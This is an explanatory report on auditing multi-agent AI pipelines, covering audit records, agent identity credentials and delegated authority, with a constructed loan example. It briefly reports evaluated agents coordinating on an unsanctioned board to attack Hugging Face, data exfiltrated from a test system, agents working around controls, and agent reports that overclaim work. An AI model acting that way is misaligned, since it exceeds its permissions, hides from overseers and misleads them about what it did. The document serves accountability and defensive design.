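# Auditing Multi-Agent AI Pipelines and the Limits of What Agents Disclose About Themselves

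## What an audit of a multi-agent pipeline must establish

An audit of a multi-agent AI pipeline uses records to determine what several AI agents did on a shared task and whether they complied with a stated rule. The auditor wants to know which agent took an action, on whose authority, what data it read and where that data went. Financial auditors do much the same when they test a company's books against documents that outsiders wrote, but such documents are often missing for agents. Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that the agent's side writes the agent's log, and that by default nothing else records each action.

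### Agents, harnesses and pipelines

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading data and acting on other systems. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a database query or an outgoing email. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into a tool call, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this cycle as planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without it as an agent. Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness usually writes the log as well. The operator is the organisation that deploys and runs the system.

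A multi-agent pipeline is a set of agents that pass work and data to one another to complete one task, sometimes across organisations. They may communicate through structured messages, plain prose or shared files. An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. Commercial coding assistants already do this, with one agent giving parts of a job to several workers in parallel. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces in mid-2026, they found few deliberately built networks of agents. Simple relays, in which one agent routes a query to a specialist and then stops, were easier to find.

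Even when agents simply pass work along, an auditor can be unable to reconstruct the run. The necessary information is spread across several agents' working contexts, and when the work crosses into another company, each company's logs and identity systems remain separate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a single database write through an orchestrating agent, a subagent, a retrieval agent and a piece of connecting software. Each presents a valid credential, so every formal check passes, but nothing preserves the link between the write and the person who requested the work. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, but notes that the figure may not be representative.

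### Accountability, auditing and monitoring

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. A system must be auditable before an incident occurs, because an auditor who arrives afterwards cannot recover details that were never recorded.

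A system can be auditable without being understood. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed in advance. It distinguishes auditability from explainability, the effort to make a model's decisions understandable to people. To establish whether an agent sent a confidential sentence to an outside company, an auditor does not need to explain why the model produced it.

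Ordinary logs are not enough for an audit. Developers write them to find bugs, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that they are not guaranteed to be complete or consistent. An audit record must be usable by someone who may arrive long afterwards with only partial access to the system. Logging more events does not solve the problem. According to *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), reviewers who can see every step of a run must still work out which steps bear on a given conclusion.

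Live monitoring is separate from auditing, although it uses some of the same data. A monitor tries to stop harm while a run is in progress, so it has to act on only the part of the run it has seen so far. An auditor can read the whole run but can no longer prevent anything in it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) is an example of monitoring. It checks an agent's stream of events against European data-protection rules, and its case studies include banking.

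Two incidents recounted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* show the difference between raising an alarm and reconstructing what happened. At the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took a later investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

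Monitoring can still supply an audit with evidence. Nian and colleagues report on their program Aegis, which inspects each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The test was small and the developers ran it themselves, but it suggests that concern about speed is a weak reason not to keep records. Aegis reliably recorded which component made a call, but it recorded only part of the chain of agents behind that component, which is the information an auditor of a pipeline most needs.

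### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a tuple, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action examined, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each element depends on a separate dimension of auditability.

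| Dimension | Auditor's question | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries, approvals and handoffs, in the record; total length of the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the system complied? | Share of policies decidable from the record; delay between a violation and its discovery |
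| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person or organisation that began the task; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Grade of protection, from none to digitally signed entries; time needed to verify it |

Any one of the five can fail while the other four hold. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and the rows returned covers all the actions, but the auditor cannot reconstruct them. Failures of lifecycle coverage are harder to notice. Suppose the record shows an agent reading customer data and then sending an email, but omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the retry with different wording, and the human approval that followed. The auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent worked around a control.

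A policy π is decidable only if F(π) ⊆ F̂, where F(π) is the set of details needed to decide π and F̂ is the set of details the auditor can recover from all the relevant log entries taken together. If even one necessary detail is missing from every relevant entry, the policy is undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a developer who leaves one field out of a log format can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

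Attribution fails when agent A delegates to agent B, B calls an outside service, and the log records only B's call. The other four dimensions depend on integrity, because a record that looks perfect may be stored in a database table that anyone with write access could have edited. Signing the table later protects it only from edits made after the signing.

The argument that all five are necessary follows from the form of the verdict, and the individual failures are convincing on their own. It is less certain that the five are sufficient. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove it, have not fully audited a deployed system, and do not say what score on each measure is high enough. Their framework also covers only structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check against recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything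 that could identify a customer, because that rule depends on the meaning of text.

### Auditable claims and the three verdicts

Operators rarely publish policies in so tidy a form. They make claims. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reads a record:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
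- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The audit is modeled on an assurance engagement in accounting, where a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the work. The EU's AI Act does not guarantee that this evidence will exist, because it requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

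The claim "our agent is safe" cannot be audited because it does not specify a policy, a period, or the records to check. Without a policy that defines unsafe actions, nothing in a log could count as a breach. Two competent auditors could read the same files and reach opposite conclusions, and an operator could choose a definition of "safe" after seeing which one the files fit.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor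 names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a teaching case in which no agent was actually run. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every external email with an attachment sent in March fell within a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server that the agent does not control. A person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment. One email conforms because the logs from the agent, the server and the mail gateway all agree, but this doesn't show that the month's other emails conform. Another email was sent after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The server's log contains no grant for it, which contradicts the claim if that log is complete. For a third email, the server's log for that hour no longer exists. The auditor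 should report this case as undecidable, not as a violation, because the grant may well have existed.

The claim is easier to contradict than to support, because a single bad email can contradict it, while support requires evidence that every email was recorded. A log written only by the agent's side cannot provide that evidence. One objection is that this rewards bad record-keeping, since an operator who loses the logs gets "undecidable" where a careful one might get "contradicted". Zhao's method, which is untested, partly addresses this by having the auditor report a lost log as a finding in its own right, but Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence.

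### Disclosure before, during and after a run

Much of what an auditor receives is self-disclosure, which is anything that an agent, its harness or its operator states about the agent. The value of a disclosure depends a good deal on when it was made.

Before a run, the only record is the declared configuration, which lists the agent's tools, permissions, instructions and approval steps. An auditor can learn from it what the agent was able to do. In the email case, the configuration allowed messages to any address, although the task involved one outside lawyer. This is evidence of excessive permission, but not of what the agent sent in March. During the run, the harness logs each step. Afterwards, the agent writes a report, which is a prose summary of what it did. The model generates the report as it does any other text, and nothing in the process forces it to match the log. A report contains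 an overclaim when it describes work that the agent's own transcript shows the agent did not do.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, uses a similar division, but its evidence after the run is the finished trace, the full sequence of recorded steps, rather than the agent's account of them. Failed runs are hard to identify even from a finished trace. On 660 recorded runs from the public collection tau-bench, the benchmark scored methods by how often each ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.645 on average from partial traces and 0.665 from complete ones. A score that low can come from a thin record or a weak method, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

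### A constructed example: the loan pipeline

Consider a hypothetical lender that runs a pipeline of four agents. A loan officer submits each application to a coordinator, which distributes the work. A reader opens the applicant's file of payslips, bank statements and letters and writes a summary. A scorer, which an outside vendor runs on its own systems, returns a credit score, and a letter writer drafts the decision. In March the pipeline handles 400 applications. Thirty of the applicants' files contain a medical note, typically a doctor's letter explaining a gap in earnings. The lender claims that no medical information reached the vendor.

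The claim could be false even if no medical note is shared. The reader might write that income fell "while the applicant recovered from surgery", and the coordinator might pass on the whole summary. Reid and colleagues list this kind of leakage among the known failures of multi-agent systems, noting that prose can carry confidential details and the receiving agent cannot tell what the sender meant to include.

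As stated, the claim is no more auditable than "our agent is safe", mainly because whether something counts as "medical information" depends on what it means. A testable version might read as follows.

| Element | Constructed entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Data policy D-3, version 2. Nothing sent or opened to the vendor may contain (a) a page of a medical note, or eight or more consecutive words from one; (b) a term on the policy's fixed list of illnesses, medicines and treatments; or (c) a value with the data label "medical", which the reader must attach to everything it derives from a note |
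| Actions and period | Every message or file that left the lender's systems for the vendor, and every file that the vendor's scorer opened in the lender's document store, 1–31 March, for all 400 applications |
| Records and writers | Copies of the 30 notes (the lender's archive); full content of outgoing messages (a network gateway run by the lender's security team); grants (the authorization server); files opened (the document store); agent logs with data labels (the harnesses of the coordinator and the reader); messages received (the vendor, under its contract) |
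| Decision rule | Contradicted if one authenticated transmission in scope breaks D-3. Supported if the records capture every transmission in March and each one passes all three tests. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named |

A data label records the origin or sensitivity of data and stays with it through the pipeline. The scope includes all 400 applications because a coordinator that handles many applicants could carry a detail from one case into another. It also includes files that the scorer opened on its own because information can reach a vendor without anyone sending it. The lender is responsible for assembling the records because it runs the coordinator, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

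The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. A phrase such as "away from work on her doctor's advice" might contain none of the listed terms, so it would pass if the reader omitted the label. The label test also relies on labels that one of the audited agents writes. The gateway's copies may contain medical details, so the lender has to restrict who can open them. Nobody has yet read any of the records or reached a verdict on the claim.

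## How an agent declares and proves its identity

An audit record usually names whoever acted, but the name can refer to several things. In the hypothetical loan pipeline, "scorer" in the entry "scorer opened file" might mean a piece of software, one run of that software, the vendor that operates it, or a vendor employee who signed in under the software's account. Evidence of an agent's identity is either a declaration written by the operator or a cryptographic proof that another party can check.

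### Software, instance, operator and person

| Identity | What it refers to | In the constructed loan pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A particular version of the model, instructions, tools and harness | The scorer, version 2.3 |
| Running instance | One execution of that software, with its own working context | The run of the reader that summarised one applicant's file |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent | The vendor |
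| Person acted for | The individual whose request began the work | The loan officer who submitted the application |

A single message can involve all four. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a software vendor, gives the example of a coordinator service that authenticates itself to the network while it carries out a task for an end user.

Standards writers have changed whether one identity can cover several running instances of the same software. The WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, deals with the identity of workloads, meaning programs that run for a specific purpose. In September 2025, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, by Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, defined a workload as one running instance of software. The March 2026 revision defines it as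 software that may comprise one or more running instances, so a hundred copies of an agent can now share one workload identity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that participants at an IETF meeting found a similar imprecision in OAuth, a widely used standard for letting software act on a user's behalf.

This imprecision does little harm with an ordinary server program, which may run for months, but it matters with subagents. An agent may start dozens of them at once from the same software, and each may exist for only a minute. They can also behave differently from one another, which *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attributes to users' instructions, malfunctions and hijacking by an attacker. If one subagent out of fifty leaks a document and the log gives only the software's name, the auditor can't tell which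 one did it and can no longer inspect any of them. Network addresses may not reliably identify an agent instance either, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

Some parties that deal with a subagent don't need to know which one it is. Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it, and that knowing which software sent a request does little to help the service decide whether to allow it. An auditor who must later assign responsibility needs more information than the service did.

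### IDs for instances

Much of the later work on agent IDs builds on a proposal by Chan and colleagues. They define an instance roughly as one chat session, which includes the text the model is working from and the user who started the session. User accounts distinguish between users but not between a single user's sessions. Access tokens for online services usually identify a user or a device, and they do not identify the same agent across services.

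Their ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information that may help someone dealing with the instance, such as its documentation, past incidents or the name of the company running it. They suggest writing the identifier as a system part followed by an instance part. If the company replaces the underlying model, the system part should change. If a user saves a session and reopens it later, the identifier should stay the same, because the earlier history still helps explain the instance's behaviour.

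The most useful attribute for auditing a pipeline links each instance to the instances that started it and those it started. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several subagents, possibly hosted by different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone provider stores each subagent's ID with the call record, so investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and then to the user.

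Users can easily avoid the links. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one, and the company hosting both will see two unrelated instances. A user can also write a program that combines the outputs of two hosted agents, and neither host will detect the composite agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend only limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Their scenarios are hypothetical and don't show how often investigators would find the links intact.

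### The agent card

The best-known declaration format is the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard through which agents from different organisations exchange messages and tasks. The operator publishes the card, a short structured file, at a fixed location on its own server so that other agents can find it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the card's fields in version 1 of the protocol, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* marks which ones an operator must fill in.

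| Field | What the operator enters | Required? | Bearing on identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description | Free text | Yes | Software, as the operator describes it |
| Version | The operator's own version number | Yes | Software, if the operator updates the number |
| Supported interfaces | Network address, message format and protocol version | Yes | Where to reach the agent |
| Capabilities | Optional protocol features, such as streamed replies | Yes | None |
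| Input and output modes | Types of content the agent accepts and returns | Yes | None |
| Skills | An identifier, name, description and tags for each ability | Yes | Software, as an untested claim |
| Provider | Name and website of the organisation | No | Operator |
| Security schemes and requirements | How a caller must authenticate | No | The caller's identity, not the agent's |
| Signatures | Digital signatures over the card | No | Which key signed the card |
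| Documentation and icon | Web addresses | No | None |

The card has no field for the model, the running instance or the person the agent acts for. The provider field, which identifies the operator, is optional. An interface may include a "tenant" string that routes a request to one of several agents behind a shared address, but the protocol does not define what the string means. An operator could add the model's name through an extension, the protocol's mechanism for extra data, but no rule requires this.

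The skills field needs particular care because a valid card can list skills that nobody has tested. Google Cloud's documentation calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and describes it as something the agent is likely to succeed at. The vendor in the loan example could list "scores applications without using health information" as a skill without any test to support it.

An auditor also has to establish when the operator made the declaration. The standard fields include no date of issue or expiry, and the operator can overwrite the file. Someone who fetches the scorer's card in April gets the vendor's April version, so a lender that wants to rely on the March version has to save a copy in March.

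Chan and colleagues give a real example of an outdated declaration. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the model's system card, its main safety document, since the first release. A reader who took the card as a description of the current model would have been relying on an old description, even though nobody had impersonated anything.

An operator can protect the card by signing it. The operator first rewrites the card in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The operator then signs those bytes and attaches a header that names the key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier uses this name to find the key in a published key set, whose address can also appear in the header. The verifier should accept only algorithms on its own list. This prevents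 attacks that confuse one algorithm with another, according to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents.

The signature does not prove who signed the card. An impostor can copy the vendor's name and description into a new card, sign it with a new key and give the address of a key set that the impostor controls. That signature will verify, so the lender can detect the fraud only if it already knows from another source which keys belong to the vendor.

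### Proof by key, step by step

Chan and colleagues list three attacks that a verifiable ID must withstand. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent an ID and attribute it to someone else, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures expose an invented ID. To prevent reuse of a genuine ID, the agent's side has to bind it to individual messages.

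The IETF's current work relies on standards that predate AI agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as one more workload. The WIMSE group adopted their July draft and replaced it in September with a draft that Zhao cites as *AI Identity Management System*, or AIMS. The September draft is still a work in progress and is not binding. The July draft describes the following procedure.

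An operator first registers the agent by assigning it an identifier. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, unique within a trust domain, which is roughly the set of systems under one identity authority. The identifier must stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because audit records depend on it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts the scheme to platforms that host many agent instances for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier and never reassigns it, since reuse could make an old log entry point to the wrong agent.

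Next, an issuer gives the agent a credential, a signed statement that ties the agent's identifier to a public key. The matching private key stays with the agent. Before issuing the credential, the issuer may examine the agent's software, its hardware or the system that launched it, or it may accept the operator's word. Kasselman and colleagues leave this choice to each deployment. Two agents can therefore hold credentials that look alike even if the issuer measured the software of one and checked almost nothing about the other, so an auditor has to ask the issuer what it examined.

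The agent then presents the credential when it contacts another system. It can do this while setting up an encrypted connection, when both ends exchange certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. But if a proxy or gateway ends the connection and opens another, the final recipient sees that intermediary's identity instead of the agent's. The agent can also sign each message. One method in the draft signs the type of request, its destination and a digest of its content, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Signed messages suit an auditor better because a stored copy can still be checked months later, whereas an encrypted connection leaves no comparable signature on each message.

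To check a signed message, the recipient needs the issuer's public key, pk_I, obtained in advance. Let the credential be C = (id, pk, e), where id is the agent's identifier, pk is its public key and e is the expiry time. Let s_C be the issuer's signature on C, and s_m the signature on the message m made with the agent's private key. At time t, the recipient accepts m as coming from id only if

Verify(pk_I, C, s_C) = 1, Verify(pk, m, s_m) = 1, and t < e.

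The first condition confirms that the issuer tied this key to this identifier, and the second confirms that someone able to use the private key signed exactly this message. An attacker could still copy a valid message and resend it, so the recipient also checks that the message was meant for it and that it has not already received a message with the same unique number.

The last step is revocation, which ends a credential's validity. Kasselman and colleagues rely mainly on credentials that expire quickly, and the issuer declines to renew those it no longer trusts. Systems can also warn one another, for example that an agent's risk level has changed, and a recipient must then stop using any permission that the warning cancels. An auditor who checks a March message in October will find that the credential has expired. To establish whether it was valid when the agent signed, the auditor needs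 a reliable time for the message, the issuer's March keys and a record of any revocation.

Short-lived credentials suit short-lived subagents, but they do not by themselves identify each one. The draft requires one identifier per agent, but under WIMSE's current definition a workload may have many running instances. Kasselman and colleagues require every audit event to include the authenticated agent identifier and a number that connects related requests, but not a separate instance identifier. Unless the operator issues an identifier to each instance, an auditor has to tell subagents apart by the request numbers or by differences in their keys.

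### Workload credentials or a registry of agents

Whether all this is enough depends partly on whether agents are ordinary workloads. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, in which a co-author of the draft explains the reasoning behind it, argues that identity standards already work on a very large scale and that developers have merely failed to combine them for agents. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) argues that no existing standard gives an autonomous agent a persistent identity anchored in hardware. Without one, he warns, a single attacker can pose as many independent agents. He proposes a federated registry, in which several organisations would maintain identities under common rules.

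For a pipeline such as the lender's, the workload approach looks sufficient because the lender and the vendor have a contract and can exchange issuer keys when they sign it. A registry is more useful when an agent encounters an unfamiliar party on the open web and has no prior contact to establish which keys to trust. Even so, an identity anchored in hardware may reveal little about which model is running, because an operator can load a different model onto the same machine.

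Neither approach covers all four identities. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, the WIMSE charter covers only the identity of running software and excludes the identities of people and static software packages. Operators have to record the person separately, usually through the grant under which the agent acts.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key signed the message. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, since an attacker could trick the model into revealing them. In practice, the harness or another program around the model therefore produces the signature. That program will sign any message that reaches it in the same way, even if a different model or a person wrote it.

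Shared accounts cause a related problem. In Zhao's constructed email case, the mail gateway shows a fourth message from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The account name is consistent with all three explanations, so the sender can't be determined. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which client program sent each message as well as the account. That would help if the person used an ordinary mail program, but less if they had copied the agent's credential.

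People can also lend or steal IDs. Chan and colleagues worry that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs will accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show how the system failed. They conclude that an ID should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. This seems right for accusations against a person, but a well-protected key may be enough for a narrower finding, such as that a message came from the vendor's systems.

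Proving an agent's identity also does not prove that it is behaving properly. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document still signs its messages validly. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could inspect the agent's interaction history for such attacks and add a certificate to its ID, though the inspector would then see the whole history. A key alone also cannot prove that an operator is running the agent it documented. In Zhao's version of this claim, the run record must identify the model, the matching versions of its tool definitions and the controls around it, such as approval steps, and all of these must agree with the documented versions.

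### How often agents identify themselves

Reliable figures on adoption are scarce. In July 2026, *A2A agent card*, by the software vendor Lumar, described agent cards as standard inside enterprise agent platforms but rare on the open web. It counted more than 150 organisations that support the protocol, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but found no verifiably identified publisher of a card on the public web. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes, as a worked example, a card that the site publishes for its own service, so Lumar's finding can't be quite right. Lumar also notes that nobody had independently measured adoption. An organisation's support for the protocol is weak evidence that its agents identify themselves to outsiders.

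IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. This suggests that many tools accept weak proof of identity, but it does not show how many agents can prove who they are, because the analysis covered tool servers. Like a fixed password, a static API key can be used by anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues reject such keys for agents because the keys convey no identity and have no cryptographic tie to the holder.

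### The scorer's key in the loan example

In the constructed loan pipeline, suppose the lender recorded the vendor's issuer key when the two companies signed their contract. Throughout March, the scorer's side signs every message to the lender, including the 400 credit scores and each request to open a file in the document store. The auditor checks the stored copies against the credentials in force at the time, and every signature verifies. The auditor can conclude that someone with access to the scorer's key signed these messages and that nobody has altered them since.

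Suppose also that the vendor replaced the scorer's model on 12 March without changing the version number on its agent card. The same harness kept signing with the same credentials, so scores from before and after the change both verify, and the auditor cannot tell from the signatures which model produced them. The auditor therefore cannot determine from this evidence whether the vendor used only the approved model. The change does not affect the lender's claim that no medical information reached the vendor, because a medical note sent to the scorer would have reached the vendor whichever model was running.

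Who used the account matters more. The lender's claim covers every file that "the vendor's scorer" opened. If a vendor employee opened an applicant's file with the scorer's credential, the document store would log the same entry as if the scorer had opened it, and the vendor could later argue that the scorer had not. The lender can prevent that dispute by defining "the scorer", before anyone examines the log, as anyone or anything using the scorer's credential.

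## How authority and data access are granted and recorded

A valid signature identifies the key behind a request, but an auditor must also establish whether the key's holder had permission to make that request. In a pipeline, this permission usually starts with a person and passes through one or more agents before it is used. The auditor then compares the permission with the access the operator declared the agent would need and the access the agent actually used.

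### From a person's approval to an access token

The IETF's drafts on agent authorization build on OAuth. The agent asks an authorization server for permission, for example to read one folder. The user signs in to that server and approves the request. The server records a grant and gives the agent an access token, a short piece of data that represents the grant. The agent sends the token with each request to the service that holds the folder, and the service either checks the token's signature or asks the authorization server whether the token is valid.

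A grant of authority is only useful to an auditor if it contains enough detail. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank, speaking at a webinar on 11 November 2026, listed what every grant should record, including the principal (the person or body represented), the grantor, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, and whether the actor may delegate further. The principal and the grantor can differ, as when a manager approves a payment for a company. Eichholtzer said governments' existing systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She said the means of confirming that an action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built".

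An agent can also obtain a grant on its own behalf, without a user's approval. Such a grant is genuine, but it is not evidence that a person agreed to anything.

### Why a confirmation is not a grant

Many agents ask the user to click "confirm" before they act, and the harness logs the click. In Zhao's constructed email case, such a click does not satisfy the firm's policy, which requires the grant to name the recipient and the attachment.

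For tx-19, the email that met the policy, the agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorization server logged the user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged delivery four seconds later. For tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address two days later, the agent's log contains only a confirmation under the user's account, and the server holds no grant. The gateway's record matches the attachment in the agent's log, which confirms what the agent sent.

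The audited side writes the confirmation itself, so a faulty interface, or a harness that logged a click nobody made, would leave the same entry as a real approval. The authorization server writes its record outside the agent's control, and the grant specifies what the person approved. The IETF's AIMS draft, as quoted by Zhao, also says that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant.

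Zhao also gives a short proof that a confirmation recorded only by the audited side cannot support a claim of human approval. The same records could exist whether or not a person approved the action. A decision rule that reads them must return the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot return "supported" without sometimes being wrong. The proof assumes that independent parties such as the gateway record events accurately and that the audited side can't alter those records.

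Tx-23 counts as a violation because it broke the firm's policy, which doesn't mean that the user objected to the email. The user may well have clicked the button. The firm could adopt a policy that accepts confirmations, but its claim of human approval would then depend on a log written by the agent's side.

People who must approve every email separately may also stop reading the requests, so Zhao's policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Neither this grant nor the confirmation shows what the person understood. The AIMS draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit arguments such as the recipient. A log that meets this minimum could show that the agent had permission to send an email without showing to whom.

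Some actions, such as a large payment, need a human decision at the moment they happen. Reece (2026) sets out requirements for evidence of that decision in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an IETF draft that does not propose a solution. The evidence must be tied to the exact action, its arguments and the person it is for. It may authorize the action only once, and a refused attempt must not use it up. Reece acknowledges that this evidence cannot work if the agent runs with the person's own credentials, because there is then no way to distinguish the approver from the agent.

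### Narrowing authority at each handoff

When an agent starts a subagent, it should pass on only the authority that the subagent needs. It can do this through token exchange, an OAuth extension in which the agent presents its token to an authorization server and gets a new one with a narrower scope, meaning fewer permitted operations. In the constructed loan pipeline, the coordinator might have permission to read an applicant's file and issue a decision letter. It would obtain a token for the reader agent that permits only reading the file.

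If A₀ is the authority that the person granted and Aᵢ is the authority held after the i-th handoff, the rule is

Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

Even a correctly narrowed chain can allow the wrong action. Suppose the reader may open loan files, and a misleading instruction leads it to open one belonging to another loan officer's client. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. Reece therefore requires two checks, allowing an action x only if x ∈ Aₙ ∩ Eₚ, where Eₚ is the set of actions that the person p is entitled to take. Giving the agent all of the loan officer's permissions instead would be a poor solution, because anyone who took over the agent would gain them too.

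To make both checks, the service has to identify the user as well as the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a sample token for an agent that adds an event to a user's calendar. The token's main fields are as follows.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | authz.example | The authorization server |
| Subject | agent-42 | The acting agent |
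| Audience | calendar.service | The service that should accept the token |
| Scope | calendar.write | The permitted operation |
| Delegation chain | user-123, agent-42 | The user, followed by the agent |
| Trace ID | trace-abc | A label shared by all records of the task |
| Parent ID | int-001 | The record of the request that led to this action |

The subject field names the agent in the draft's sample, but the draft's description of roles assigns that field to the user, so a service that logged only the subject could record either one. The token-exchange standard has a separate field for the acting party, "act", which can hold a nested series of agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the cryptographic chain in that field and use the plain list to link records, although their sample shows only the list.

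A token can name everyone in the chain without proving that each handoff narrowed the authority. Reece notes that the narrowing often depends on the issuer's policy, which a service elsewhere can't check from the token. Token exchange also doesn't let any service verify that the user named at the end is the user who began the task. To establish either point, an auditor needs the authorization server's records of the exchanges as well as the final token.

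South and colleagues (2025), whom Zhao cites, argue for authenticated delegation, in which other parties can verify who authorized an agent to act. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST published ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as calling for minimal, temporary and revocable access that is traceable to whoever launched the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten.

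### When the chain crosses organisations

Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each company may have a record of its own step, but the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

Within one organisation, a service can usually check a token with the authorization server. Reece argues that across organisations, services need to be able to accept or reject a token without making that call. The call slows down each request, fails if the other organisation's server is unavailable, and reveals to that organisation when and where its agent is working. Without the call, the service has to rely on the token and on keys it obtained earlier. It can download an unfamiliar organisation's keys automatically,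 but someone still has to establish that the keys belong to the real organisation.

Without a live check, revocation takes longer to have an effect. Suppose an airline downloads a list of revoked permissions every 30 minutes. If the user's company revokes a permission just after a download, the airline may keep accepting it for almost half an hour. Reece wants a fixed limit on the age of the list, after which the service must refuse requests, but does not ask for immediate revocation. An auditor who finds an action taken ten minutes after revocation needs to know which copy of the list the service had, because the service may have followed its rules.

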